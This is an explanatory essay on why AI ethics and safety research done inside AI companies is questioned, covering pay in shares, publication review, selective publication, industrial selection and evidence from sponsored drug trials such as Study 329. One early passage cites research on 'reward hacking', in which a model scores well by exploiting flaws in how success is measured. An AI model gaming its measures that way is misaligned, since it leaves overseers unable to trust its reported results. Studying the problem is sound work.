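# The credibility of AI ethics and safety research done inside AI companies

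## Who does ethics and safety research inside AI companies, and why its credibility is questioned

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems employ researchers to study the harm those systems do or could do. Some of these companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. In-house research, done by a company's own employees, often examines that company's own products. Critics question its credibility because the company pays the researchers, is sometimes the source of most of their wealth, controls the data they work from and has a say in what they publish.

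In-house ethics research covers effects on people and society, including whether a model treats some groups worse than others, what happens to private data, how automation affects jobs, and how much electricity and water the computing uses. In-house safety research covers the behaviour of the model itself. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend), tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with a cyberattack, and work on safeguards. The two fields are not sharply separated. Google DeepMind's publication list for the winter of 2024–25 includes a paper on curbing "reward hacking", in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how its trainers measure success, and, a few entries away, a theory of what counts as appropriate behaviour for generative AI.

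This work appears in journal and conference papers, reports on company websites, and system cards, which are the safety documents developers issue with new models. System cards mostly report first-party evaluation, in which a developer tests its own model. Testing by anyone else is third-party evaluation. Most of the research in system cards is pre-deployment, meaning it is done before release. Post-deployment research examines what happens once people use the model.

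These jobs are fairly new. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in industry who work on "responsible AI", a label that covers fairness, privacy, accessibility and safety. In the earlier studies, individual enthusiasts typically did the work, while studies from about 2023 describe dedicated engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. More than 120 of the papers mention that companies often give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development, and many describe short-staffed teams and insecure jobs. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so the review is itself partly in-house research, and its main complaint is unflattering to industry. This is some evidence that in-house research can be critical of industry, but it is limited because the complaint concerns companies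 in general, many of them far from the frontier, and rests largely on interviews.

### From a question to a publication

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer suspects that the company's chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English, and wants to find out.

An employer influences research before it begins, because managers decide whom to hire and what the job includes. A company can also make rules about topics. In 2020 Google asked its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects, according to HR Career's *Google baulks at research terms*. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) lists subjects including the oil industry, China and bias in Google's own services, so the chatbot study would have needed that consultation if someone had proposed it at Google.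 Google told its staff, on an internal page quoted by the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin, that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

Next the researcher needs records of real conversations, probably an internal version of the model, and time on the company's chips. Somebody has to approve each of these, and lawyers may object to the data. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, cite four Meta employees who told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers against gathering sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality headsets. The employees also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta answered that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Advice against collecting data is harder for outsiders to detect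 than deletion, because it leaves no document to leak.

Researchers also choose how to design and analyze a study, including which users to compare, which answers count as worse, and how strong a difference has to be before they report it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta, whose researchers had used a lenient cut-off (p < 0.1) when measuring benefits to well-being. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect, and the usual cut-off is 0.05. In a collaboration on the 2020 US election, the researchers instead applied a stricter correction for testing many outcomes at once. One result, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform, had a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, so it no longer counted as significant. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and the example doesn't prove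 that anyone steered the results, but it shows how much room researchers have to do so. A company can also try several designs in private before settling on one.

A finished draft goes to publication review, the company's internal approval process, which may involve scientific, legal, communications and policy staff. Reviewers at Google routinely checked papers for trade secrets, and the sensitive-topics process added another round of review. Commercial rivalry has since given companies another reason to withhold papers. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), an excerpt from a Financial Times report, describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and says researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* attributes the stricter checks to fear of helping competitors. Withholding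 a paper for this reason differs from hiding harm, but in both cases readers outside the company cannot see the paper.

A company publishes selectively when it releases some results and withholds others because of what they show. Outsiders can seldom establish this directly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Facebook's staff have published on a measure that appeared to reduce hate speech, but they know of no publication from the company about measures that failed or made things worse. They suspect that such failures exist. This is reasonable, but journals everywhere prefer successes, so the company can't be responsible for the whole gap.

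The last step is choosing where to publish. If the researcher submits the chatbot study to a journal or conference, independent experts read it first (peer review). They can catch a bad inference, but they usually see only the manuscript and not the analyses the company left out. A report on the company's own website may have no outside review at all. The field's main venues also have not historically required declarations of interest. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched 10,772 conference papers from 2015 to 2019 and found three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

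### Pay in shares, and promises of silence

Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares, usually through options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the employee has met certain conditions, typically staying long enough. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, staff options and stock units covered about 2.8 billion shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) puts this at roughly $43.9 million for each of some 5,300 employees, before subtracting what option holders must pay for their shares. Holdings vary widely, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reports that at least 400 early hires would hold $100 million or more. Employees other than the founders could sell up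 to 10% on the first day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings, which leaves more than half of a holding exposed to the share price for longer.

A single paper on chatbot bias probably won't affect that price, but a finding that delays a major model might lower it, and the researcher responsible would share in the loss.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, also describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board, and says the company intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". The company therefore saw value in having people without a financial stake choose most of the board, though its researchers generally have such a stake.

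Researchers at AI companies disagree about how much owning shares in their employer sways them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained his move from a grant-making organisation to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He expected to accept shares and called the conflict of interest real, but weighed it against the money he could give away and his own security and freedom. In the discussion below the post, an Anthropic employee wrote that the value of the shares hardly affected decisions, and that friends, status and a wish to belong were much stronger pressures. Another commenter replied that failing to notice an influence is poor evidence of its absence. Hagendorff and Meding give this reply some support by citing studies in which doctors who reported no bias from financial incentives turned out to be biased. It is a reasonable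 guess that the same is true of AI researchers.

Technology companies also generally bind their scientists with extensive non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal confidential information. Non-disparagement agreements, often signed on leaving, forbid criticism of the company. Terms vary from person to person. Carlsmith agreed his with Anthropic before starting. The company approves what he writes about his work there, but he may write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and the published version still includes his judgement that the company has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction. Such review therefore doesn't always remove criticism. But Carlsmith was already a well-known writer on the subject, and a junior employee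 may not get the same terms.

### Conflict of interest, bias and credibility

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence "professional judgment or actions regarding a primary interest". A US Institute of Medicine committee developed this definition in 2009 for doctors and medical researchers, but it applies to AI companies with little change. A researcher's primary interest is the integrity of the research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. The committee considered most of them legitimate within limits, and explained that policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it necessarily corrupts more.

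Under this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences anyone, so every in-house researcher who studies their employer's product has one. Pointing this out describes their job and does not accuse them of anything. Calling the work biased is a further claim, that the secondary interest distorted it, and requires separate evidence.

Researchers often object that people should judge the work and not the interests behind it. The committee answered that many people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage has occurred. Many research decisions are also close calls, where a reader has to trust the person who made them. Credibility is therefore different from truth. It is how much reason a reader has to believe a result, given what the reader can check. A system card can be accurate in every line and still give an outsider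 little reason to believe it, and the committee warned that even valid research may not be accepted when secondary interests are prominent. Likewise, pointing out who paid for a finding does not refute it.

Arguments about company research tend to run together three questions, which need different evidence:

- Agenda: does working for a company change which questions people study? A skew here is agenda bias, and every published answer could still be correct.
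- Findings: does it change the answers? In other industries researchers have looked for a funding effect, a tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies do.
- Reception: how do readers treat the work once they know where it comes from, and are they right to?

In the chatbot case, the company might decline to approve the study, approve it but soften the result, or publish an honest result that nobody outside the company believes. Publication counts are some evidence of whether companies approve studies, but almost none of whether they soften the results or whether outsiders believe them.

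### The case for doing the research inside

The best argument for in-house research is that insiders can see things nobody else can. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are critics, accept much of this. Companies know how their products work, hold the data, and have strong incentives to find problems before a regulator or a newspaper does. Technology companies are better placed than most because their products routinely record users' behaviour.

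In AI, company researchers' advantage in access extends to systems the public has never used. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe staff alarm about models still inside the companies. Outsiders could not have tested those models without special access. Researchers who can compare versions of a model from different stages of training also have some chance of learning where an unwanted behavior came from, while users of the finished product can observe only the behavior itself.

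Researchers inside a company can also get problems fixed. Anthropic says it tests its models before release, then updates its usage policy and its classifiers, the programs that detect unwanted uses, based on how people use the models. An academic who finds the same flaw can publish it but must rely on the company to act. Carlsmith adds that AI companies are well placed to set an example in testing for danger and to share evidence of danger credibly. A warning ought to carry extra weight when the person giving it stands to lose money by it. One commenter on his post doubted that such warnings carry extra weight in public discussion, having often heard people dismiss talk of extinction as good for business.

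Access, however, gives insiders only the chance to learn about problems, and their companies may not disclose what they learn. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung damage, and that Exxon's scientists accurately forecast global warming from the late 1970s, but the companies kept these findings to themselves. Insiders also have less power to fix problems than it seems if Deng and colleagues are right about how often ethics and safety work loses out to product development. Carlsmith acknowledges that gathering safety researchers in one company has downsides for everyone else, including group-think and a reluctance to criticise the company.

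Insiders' greater access is partly the companies' choice. Some material, such as users' private conversations, would be hard to share. But developers can let outsiders test unreleased models, and some do, on negotiated terms. Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, have sought significant control over what these evaluators may publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). To the extent that companies could give outsiders more access and don't, insiders' exclusive access is a weaker reason to rely on their research.

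## How a sponsor can bias research without anyone cheating

A company can get favourable research even if all the researchers are honest and all the published numbers are right. Psychologists and philosophers of science have described five ways this can happen. Researchers may lean towards their employer on close calls without noticing, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The company may publish selectively. It may support people whose methods already tend to give welcome results, which is known as industrial selection. It may prefer study designs that are unlikely to detect harm. Or it may pay for sound research on other causes of the harm its product does.

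Experiments directly support motivated reasoning. Support for selective publication and industrial selection comes more from arithmetic, computer simulations and history. These show that the two practices can mislead readers, but not how often companies use them.

### Close calls

Researchers have shown motivated reasoning with a mock lawsuit. They gave two people the same papers about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and randomly assigned one to be the plaintiff, suing for $100,000, and the other to be the defendant. Each guessed how much a judge with the same papers had awarded. Plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice defendants'. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, meaning that people weigh the same evidence differently depending on which side they are on.

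Warning people about the bias did not reduce it. They expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested another remedy when they ran the lawsuit with 98 business students. They rewarded accurate guesses and asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case first. The average gap between the plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was about $4,700 in those pairs and about $21,800 in the others. Knowing about a conflict of interest therefore probably doesn't protect a researcher much, but having to write out the case against their own conclusion might.

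Auditors are a closer comparison, since a company pays them to judge its own accounts. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five cases that the accounting rules did not settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second 21%. The difference is modest, but the groups differed only in what they had read about an imaginary client. A second measure, how favourably the auditors themselves valued the disputed items, differed in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

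In another of their experiments, 56 people advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. Each then gave a valuation that only the experimenter saw, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had affected their valuation, buyers' advisers guessed about $0.13 million on average, though their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts' estimate. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals so often fail to notice how a conflict of interest has affected them.

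Some advisers received a flat fee, others received a share of their client's gains, and others could hope for future business. The type of incentive made no significant difference to their private valuations. This fits the view of the Anthropic employee who thought friends and belonging swayed people more than shares did. The support is weak, though, because the groups were small and the sums were a few dollars, while some AI researchers hold shares worth millions. Still, the result suggests that taking away researchers' shares would not remove the bias, since advisers on a flat fee were biased too.

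In the chatbot study described earlier, a researcher could lean the same way on every small choice, such as whether to drop an unusual batch of conversations, and still sincerely say they had been fair.

### Releasing some studies and not others

Suppose a product raises the rate of some harm from 10% to 15%. Twenty teams each compare 200 users with 200 non-users and apply the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. Chance differences between groups this small are large, so each team has only about a one in three chance of detecting the harm, compared with about four in five if each group had around 700 people. On average, about seven teams detect the harm and thirteen miss it, even though nobody has made a mistake.

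A reader who sees all twenty studies has good reason to worry, because if the product were harmless, chance alone would produce about one significant result, not seven.

Now suppose the sponsor releases only the thirteen studies that found no significant harm. A reader who looks only at their conclusions will probably decide that the product is safe. Pooling the data from those studies would still show about three extra cases per hundred users. That is below the true figure of five, but with a combined 2,600 people in each group, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

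To mislead people who pool the data, a sponsor has to select more carefully which studies to release, and small studies make this easier. With 200 people per group, users do better than non-users in only about one study in twenty. If the sponsor instead splits the same 8,000 people into 200 studies with 20 per group, users do better in about 46 of them. By publishing only those 46, the sponsor could present genuine data in which the product seems to protect people.

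In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated this strategy on a computer, with the tobacco industry in mind. Their simulated scientists choose between a familiar treatment that works half the time and a new one that, unknown to them, works slightly better. Each scientist tests whichever treatment looks better, shares the results with colleagues, and updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policy makers run no tests and start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and also from a propagandist, who passes on only results that make the new treatment look worse.

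In many runs the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. The propagandist did best by splitting its data into the smallest possible studies. It didn't need to do research, because it could circulate independent scientists' results that pointed the wrong way by chance, and this often worked better than producing its own. Policy makers were harder to fool when they listened to more scientists, when the studies were larger, and when the difference between the treatments was greater.

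The policy makers in this simulation treat the propagandist's results like anyone else's, whereas a real regulator might wonder why they all point the same way. Technology companies can also run experiments on millions of users, and chance will seldom hide a sizable harm in studies that large. But they can still choose which outcomes to publish. Most products do some good and some harm, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues list papers from Meta reporting that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote. They accept that each finding may be true, but object that the findings together give an incomplete picture.

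### Supporting a convenient method

A sponsor can also change what readers find without withholding anything. Suppose twenty laboratories study whether a product is harmful. Ten use a method that finds harm 60% of the time, and ten use one that finds it 20% of the time. If each laboratory publishes ten studies, 80 of the 200 (40%) report harm.

A company then funds the ten laboratories that use the 20% method, and their output triples. They now publish 300 studies, of which 60 report harm. The other ten laboratories still publish 100 studies, of which 60 report harm. In total, 120 of the 400 studies, or 30%, report harm. Nobody has changed a result or a method, and more studies report harm than before, but a study picked at random is less likely to report it.

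Laboratories also train new researchers. If these newcomers pick up methods in proportion to how much each laboratory publishes, three in four will learn the 20% method. Once they have replaced the original researchers, fifteen laboratories will use that method and five will use the other. The share of studies reporting harm would then stay at 30% even if the company stopped paying, and would drop to 24% if it kept tripling the favoured group's output.

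Holman and Bruner (2017) named this process in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* and illustrated it with the history of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so many cardiologists expected the drugs to save lives, but they disagreed about how to test this. A group at Harvard around Bernard Lown counted deaths, which takes years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which takes days or weeks and tends to make the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the quicker method. The researchers who used it published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and by the mid-1980s even researchers without company money were using it. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs increased them. Estimates of how many people the drugs killed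 run to tens of thousands or more.

Morganroth had favoured the quick method before companies paid him, and Holman and Bruner don't accuse him of anything. Several company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Robert Winkle was another early enthusiast, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously. Holman and Bruner treat this as selection, since nobody made Winkle change his mind. But colleagues who heard about the cancellation could have taken it as a warning, so selection and pressure may be hard to separate.

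Their simulation removes pressure. Its twenty researchers care only about the truth and ignore who funds them, yet company money still makes the group less likely to settle on the right answer. This happens only if researchers use different methods, the most productive gain influence, and the company chooses whom to fund. Public money makes the problem worse when it goes to the most productive researchers, because some of them are productive thanks to the company's funding. It helps when the public funder ignores company-funded work in judging applicants.

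Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that Holman and Bruner's simulated company knows from the start which result each scientist's method tends to favor, which no real sponsor could. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the company learns by trial and error whose results suit it. They expected this change to weaken the company's effect, but the company could still disrupt the scientists' agreement on the truth. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random partly counteracted the disruption.

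The twenty-laboratory example does not specify which method is right. If the 20% method were accurate, the company's money would have improved the literature. So showing that a company funds like-minded researchers does not by itself show that it has biased a field. There must also be a reason to think the favoured method is worse, and in the case of the heart drugs, the deaths eventually provided that reason.

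### Designs and distractions

A study's design can determine much of its result before anyone collects data. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto list design choices in drug research that can pass standard quality checks, including testing a new drug against an unsuitable competitor or the wrong dose of one, and measuring a poor proxy for the outcome that matters. Design choices can also bias technology research. Many experiments on social media ask people to stop using a platform for a few weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that if depression or polarisation builds up over years, a short break may not reverse it, so the experiment can find little effect even if the harm is real.

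They also describe research by Twitter (now X) on notes that users write to correct misleading posts. The researchers found a meaningful drop in engagement with a post after a note appeared. Most sharing had already happened by then, so counting from when the post went up would have shown a much smaller drop. Both measurements are legitimate, but the first shows whether a note works once it is there, and the second shows whether the system stops misinformation from spreading. Meta's varying significance thresholds raise a similar problem, since each was defensible on its own. Later researchers often copy earlier designs, so people with no tie to the company can also end up repeating a convenient choice.

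Research can mislead even when it is well designed and fully published. *Industrial Distraction* (Freeborn and O'Connor, 2024) analyses cases in which companies fund and share accurate, often high-quality work that distracts people from the harm a product does. The distraction works because people stop looking for causes once they think they have enough. Someone who knows that obesity is rising and then learns that people exercise less is less likely to blame sugar, even though the finding about exercise may be true and useful and sugar may matter as much as before.

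Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in research that attributes a platform's problems to its users. Facebook produced a study arguing that users' own choices contributed more to polarisation than its algorithm did, and several companies supported work on "nudges" that discourage people from sharing falsehoods. An AI company could likewise publish careful work on how people misuse chatbots and very little on how a chatbot's design encourages misuse. It could do this with good intentions, because user behaviour is a legitimate subject and often easier to study than design.

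### Employees, grantees and the traces they leave

A company has more control over its staff than over academics who take its grants, because it owns its staff's results and approves their papers. Its control over grantees mostly consists of choosing whom to fund, although some contracts and data agreements give it more.

| Mechanism | Employees | Grantees | What it would leave in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
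| Motivated reasoning | Applies to every close call | Applies, probably less strongly, through hope of another grant | Outsiders who reanalyse the same data reach less favourable answers |
| Selective publication | Applies wherever the company approves papers | Applies if the sponsor can block a paper or the grantee holds it back | Few unfavourable results; registered or leaked studies that never appeared |
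| Industrial selection | Works through hiring and promotion | Works through the choice of whom to fund | Researchers' results look the same before and after the money, while their methods spread |
| Choice of design | Applies, and the company can reject designs unseen | Applies if the sponsor approves designs or supplies the data | Short studies, weak comparisons or convenient outcomes, visible in published methods |
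| Distraction | Works through the topics managers assign | Works through the topics a sponsor funds | Sound results on subjects that lead away from the product |

Holman and Bruner wrote about funding, so applying their idea to hiring is an inference, though a natural one. If a company hires safety researchers who already think its approach is sound, those researchers can truthfully say that the job never changed their minds. Comparing their views before and after they joined would not reveal this bias.

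Reanalysing a company's published data is a good test for motivated reasoning but a poor one for most other kinds of sponsor bias. Studies that survived selective publication would pass it, as would sound work that distracts from other topics. The signs of these biases also have innocent explanations. A shortage of unfavourable results may mean that the product is safe, and a cluster of studies on one topic may mean that the topic is important. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about academic language research that depends heavily on company models and datasets. Without proof of intent, or knowledge of what researchers would have done otherwise, it is very hard to tell corporate capture from mutually beneficial collaboration. Medicine has better evidence than most fields because researchers there have compared large numbers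 of sponsored and unsponsored trials.

### Judging a study on its merits

Some industry scientists object that people should judge the work and not the interests behind it. Holman and Bruner quote three of them, Brain, Stavely and Ortego, who wrote in 2016 that researchers in government, industry and universities come from the same institutions and often the same laboratories. They called it "completely irrational" to suspect one group because of its affiliation.

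None of the five mechanisms needs a dishonest scientist. The objection is right that company scientists are no less honest or well trained than others, but that doesn't answer the worry about bias. The objection is also right about work that readers can check completely. If a company publishes a mathematical proof, or a program that anyone can run, the employer hardly matters.

The bigger difficulty is that readers can't see unpublished studies or rejected designs. Each of the thirteen studies that missed the harm has reasonable methods, genuine data and an accurate report. A reviewer could check all thirteen, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a false belief about the product because the other seven are missing. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that when evidence is hard to get or points both ways, readers need a complete and unbiased sample of it. Examining one study closely doesn't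 tell them whether they have such a sample.

Suppose a reader thinks a product is equally likely to be harmless or to raise the rate of harm from 10% to 15%. An independent team that would publish any result runs one study and finds no significant effect. Such a study would find no significant effect about 67% of the time if the product is harmful and 95% of the time if it is harmless, so the reader should lower the probability that the product is harmful from 50% to about 41%.

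Now suppose the identical paper comes from a company that ran twenty such studies and would release only one that found no significant effect. The company would almost certainly have had one to release whether or not the product was harmful, so the reader has learned nothing and should stay at 50%. The two papers differ as evidence, despite being identical, because the company chose this one for its result.

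Readers seldom know how many studies a company ran, so they have to guess, and they can reasonably base the guess on the company's interest in the answer. That interest justifies giving less weight to results the company would welcome and perhaps more to unwelcome ones, unless alarming findings also benefit the company. Readers should reduce the weight of welcome results by less if the company can show that it committed to publishing before it saw the data. Independent researchers also leave studies unpublished, so their results shouldn't automatically get full weight.

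Discounting papers because of their funding works less well against industrial selection. A cardiologist in 1985 who marked down Morganroth's papers for this reason would have been suspicious for the wrong reason, since Morganroth would have used the same method without the funding. The cardiologist would also have trusted papers by researchers without company money who had adopted the method because everyone else was using it. Asking whether suppressing irregular heartbeats kept patients alive would have helped more than checking who paid for the research.

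## What drug trials show about the effect of sponsorship

The effect of sponsorship is easiest to measure in medicine, because companies and independent researchers often test the same drugs by similar methods, and published trials usually name their funders. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry's influence since the mid-1990s. Together, they show that company-funded trials favour the company's product more often than other trials do. The evidence on why this happens is weaker, but it points mainly to selective publication.

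### Better results from equally sound trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. It is still the current edition of the review, which is published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent trials favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of sponsored trials do.

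The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on side effects, and the estimate was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship mattered. That is a serious gap in applying these findings to AI safety research, which is mostly about harm.

They also compared the studies on the standard warning signs of a biased trial. Sponsored and independent studies did about equally well at assigning patients to treatments at random, preventing researchers from foreseeing the next assignment, limiting how many patients they lost track of, and reporting all the outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

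A reader who graded each trial on its methods would therefore have had no reason to trust the sponsored ones less. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that standard quality checks cannot explain the bias. We would expect this if companies were withholding sound studies with unwelcome results, as in the previous section's example of the thirteen published studies. The check for unreported outcomes is also weak, because a published paper may give no sign that its authors measured an outcome and left it out.

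Conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored papers than in other papers (a ratio of 0.83, based on six comparisons), a sign of bias that readers could have spotted. Readers who relied on the results and ignored the conclusions would have avoided some of the bias, but the results were skewed in the same direction.

The effect may be stronger in some branches of medicine than in others. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven studies of sponsorship in surgery, five of which found a significant link with positive results. Most of the eleven did not search for trials systematically, so the mixed findings may be due as much to the studies' methods as to surgery itself.

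### Do companies just test better drugs?

A late-stage drug trial costs about $35 million on average, so a company has good reason to run one only if it expects the drug to work. Public funders may be more willing to test doubtful treatments. Sponsored trials could therefore have better results even without bias. Most of the studies behind the Cochrane figures compared trials of different drugs, so they cannot rule this out.

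Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided the problem by comparing trials of exactly the same drugs. For example, Wyeth paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them, but in only one of the three trials that had other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, so Oostrom repeated the comparison across 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

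On average, a drug's advantage over the placebo or the weakest treatment in its trial was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its manufacturer was involved. (A standard deviation measures how widely results vary.) That difference is about half the average advantage, which was 0.35 standard deviations. The drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to come first in its trial, from a base of 39%.

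Oostrom found that companies fund trials of more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors to test them against, so the simple comparisons in earlier research mix bias with sensible choices. But the sponsorship effect remained when Oostrom compared trials of the same drug against the same competitor. The effect was larger in comparisons where companies had funded all the trials. In those comparisons, the same drug looked better when its maker was involved and worse when only a rival was, which is hard to explain if companies are simply backing good drugs.

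Timing might still explain part of the effect. A drug wins approval partly because its early trials went well, and some of that success is chance, so later trials by other people will tend to look worse. When Oostrom used only trials published after approval, the effect shrank by 15% but did not disappear. The evidence comes mainly from antidepressants, since the effect in antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Nobody assigned sponsors at random, so other differences between trials, such as how closely staff monitored patients, could also contribute to the effect.

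### The trials that doctors didn't see

Oostrom examined whether the design of the trials or their publication explained the effect of sponsorship. Doses, trial length, and patients' age and severity of illness explained almost none of it, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial share. Publication explained more. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were much more likely to be published, while for drugs without a sponsor in the trial, the link between good results and publication was weak. This is evidence against journals' preference for successes being the whole cause, since journals would presumably have applied the same preference to all drugs.

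It is uncertain how much of the effect comes from selective publication. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, and adding them to the sample reduced the effect by about 20%. Many more trials have no available results. If there were three of these for every trial in the sample, and they resembled the 77, the effect would fall by about 90%. Both assumptions are rough, so the evidence that publication matters is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

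Missing trials can be detected more directly in the files of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To get a drug approved, companies must give the FDA the results of all their later-stage trials, and the FDA receives the plans before the trials begin. In 2008, Turner and several co-workers compared these files with medical journals for trials of 12 antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022). They counted a trial as positive if the FDA judged that the drug had clearly beaten a placebo on the trial's main outcome, and as faithfully reported if a journal article agreed with the FDA's verdict.

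| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Positive trials faithfully reported | Nearly all | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials faithfully reported | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Average benefit over placebo in FDA files (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average benefit over placebo in journals (standard deviations) | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The older drugs worked better than a placebo on average, but journals made the benefit look about a third larger than it was. The newer drug vilazodone shows how this can happen. A doctor who searched the journals would have found two trials, both successful, but the FDA also had results from five others that had failed.

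Companies can also publish a failed trial in a way that hides the failure. Two trials of another newer drug, desvenlafaxine, found no significant benefit. The only journal article on them combined their data, used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and reported a significant benefit. It didn't give the separate results until the fifth page of the results section. For the older drug fluoxetine (Prozac), every trial's results were available, yet *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found that its benefit was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the published articles. Missing trials can't explain that difference, so it must come from how the articles reported the results.

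Turner and colleagues did not compare companies with independent researchers, so their figures show that companies' published results were misleading, but not that independent researchers' results were better. The improvement among the newer drugs is also uncertain because it rests on only four drugs. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap between the FDA's files and the journals disappeared for the newer drugs. This is only limited reassurance, because the FDA approves the doses that did well.

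### Study 329

The best-documented case is a trial of paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. From 1994, doctors at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada gave 275 adolescents either paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. SmithKline Beecham, which made paroxetine and later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for the trial and called it Study 329. The trial was randomised and double-blind, so it would have passed the most familiar quality checks. In 2001 the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* published a report by Martin Keller and 21 co-authors, who concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective.

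For *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues obtained the patient data from GSK and analysed them according to the plan written before the trial. The plan named two main outcomes and six secondary ones, and paroxetine did not do significantly better than the placebo on any of them. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The plan had specified that a difference of 4 points would matter to patients.

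The significant results in the 2001 report came from four outcomes that were not in the plan. According to the company's full trial report, these outcomes were in a separate analysis plan, which company staff wrote about two months before they learned which participants had taken which treatment. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the separate plan but never received it.

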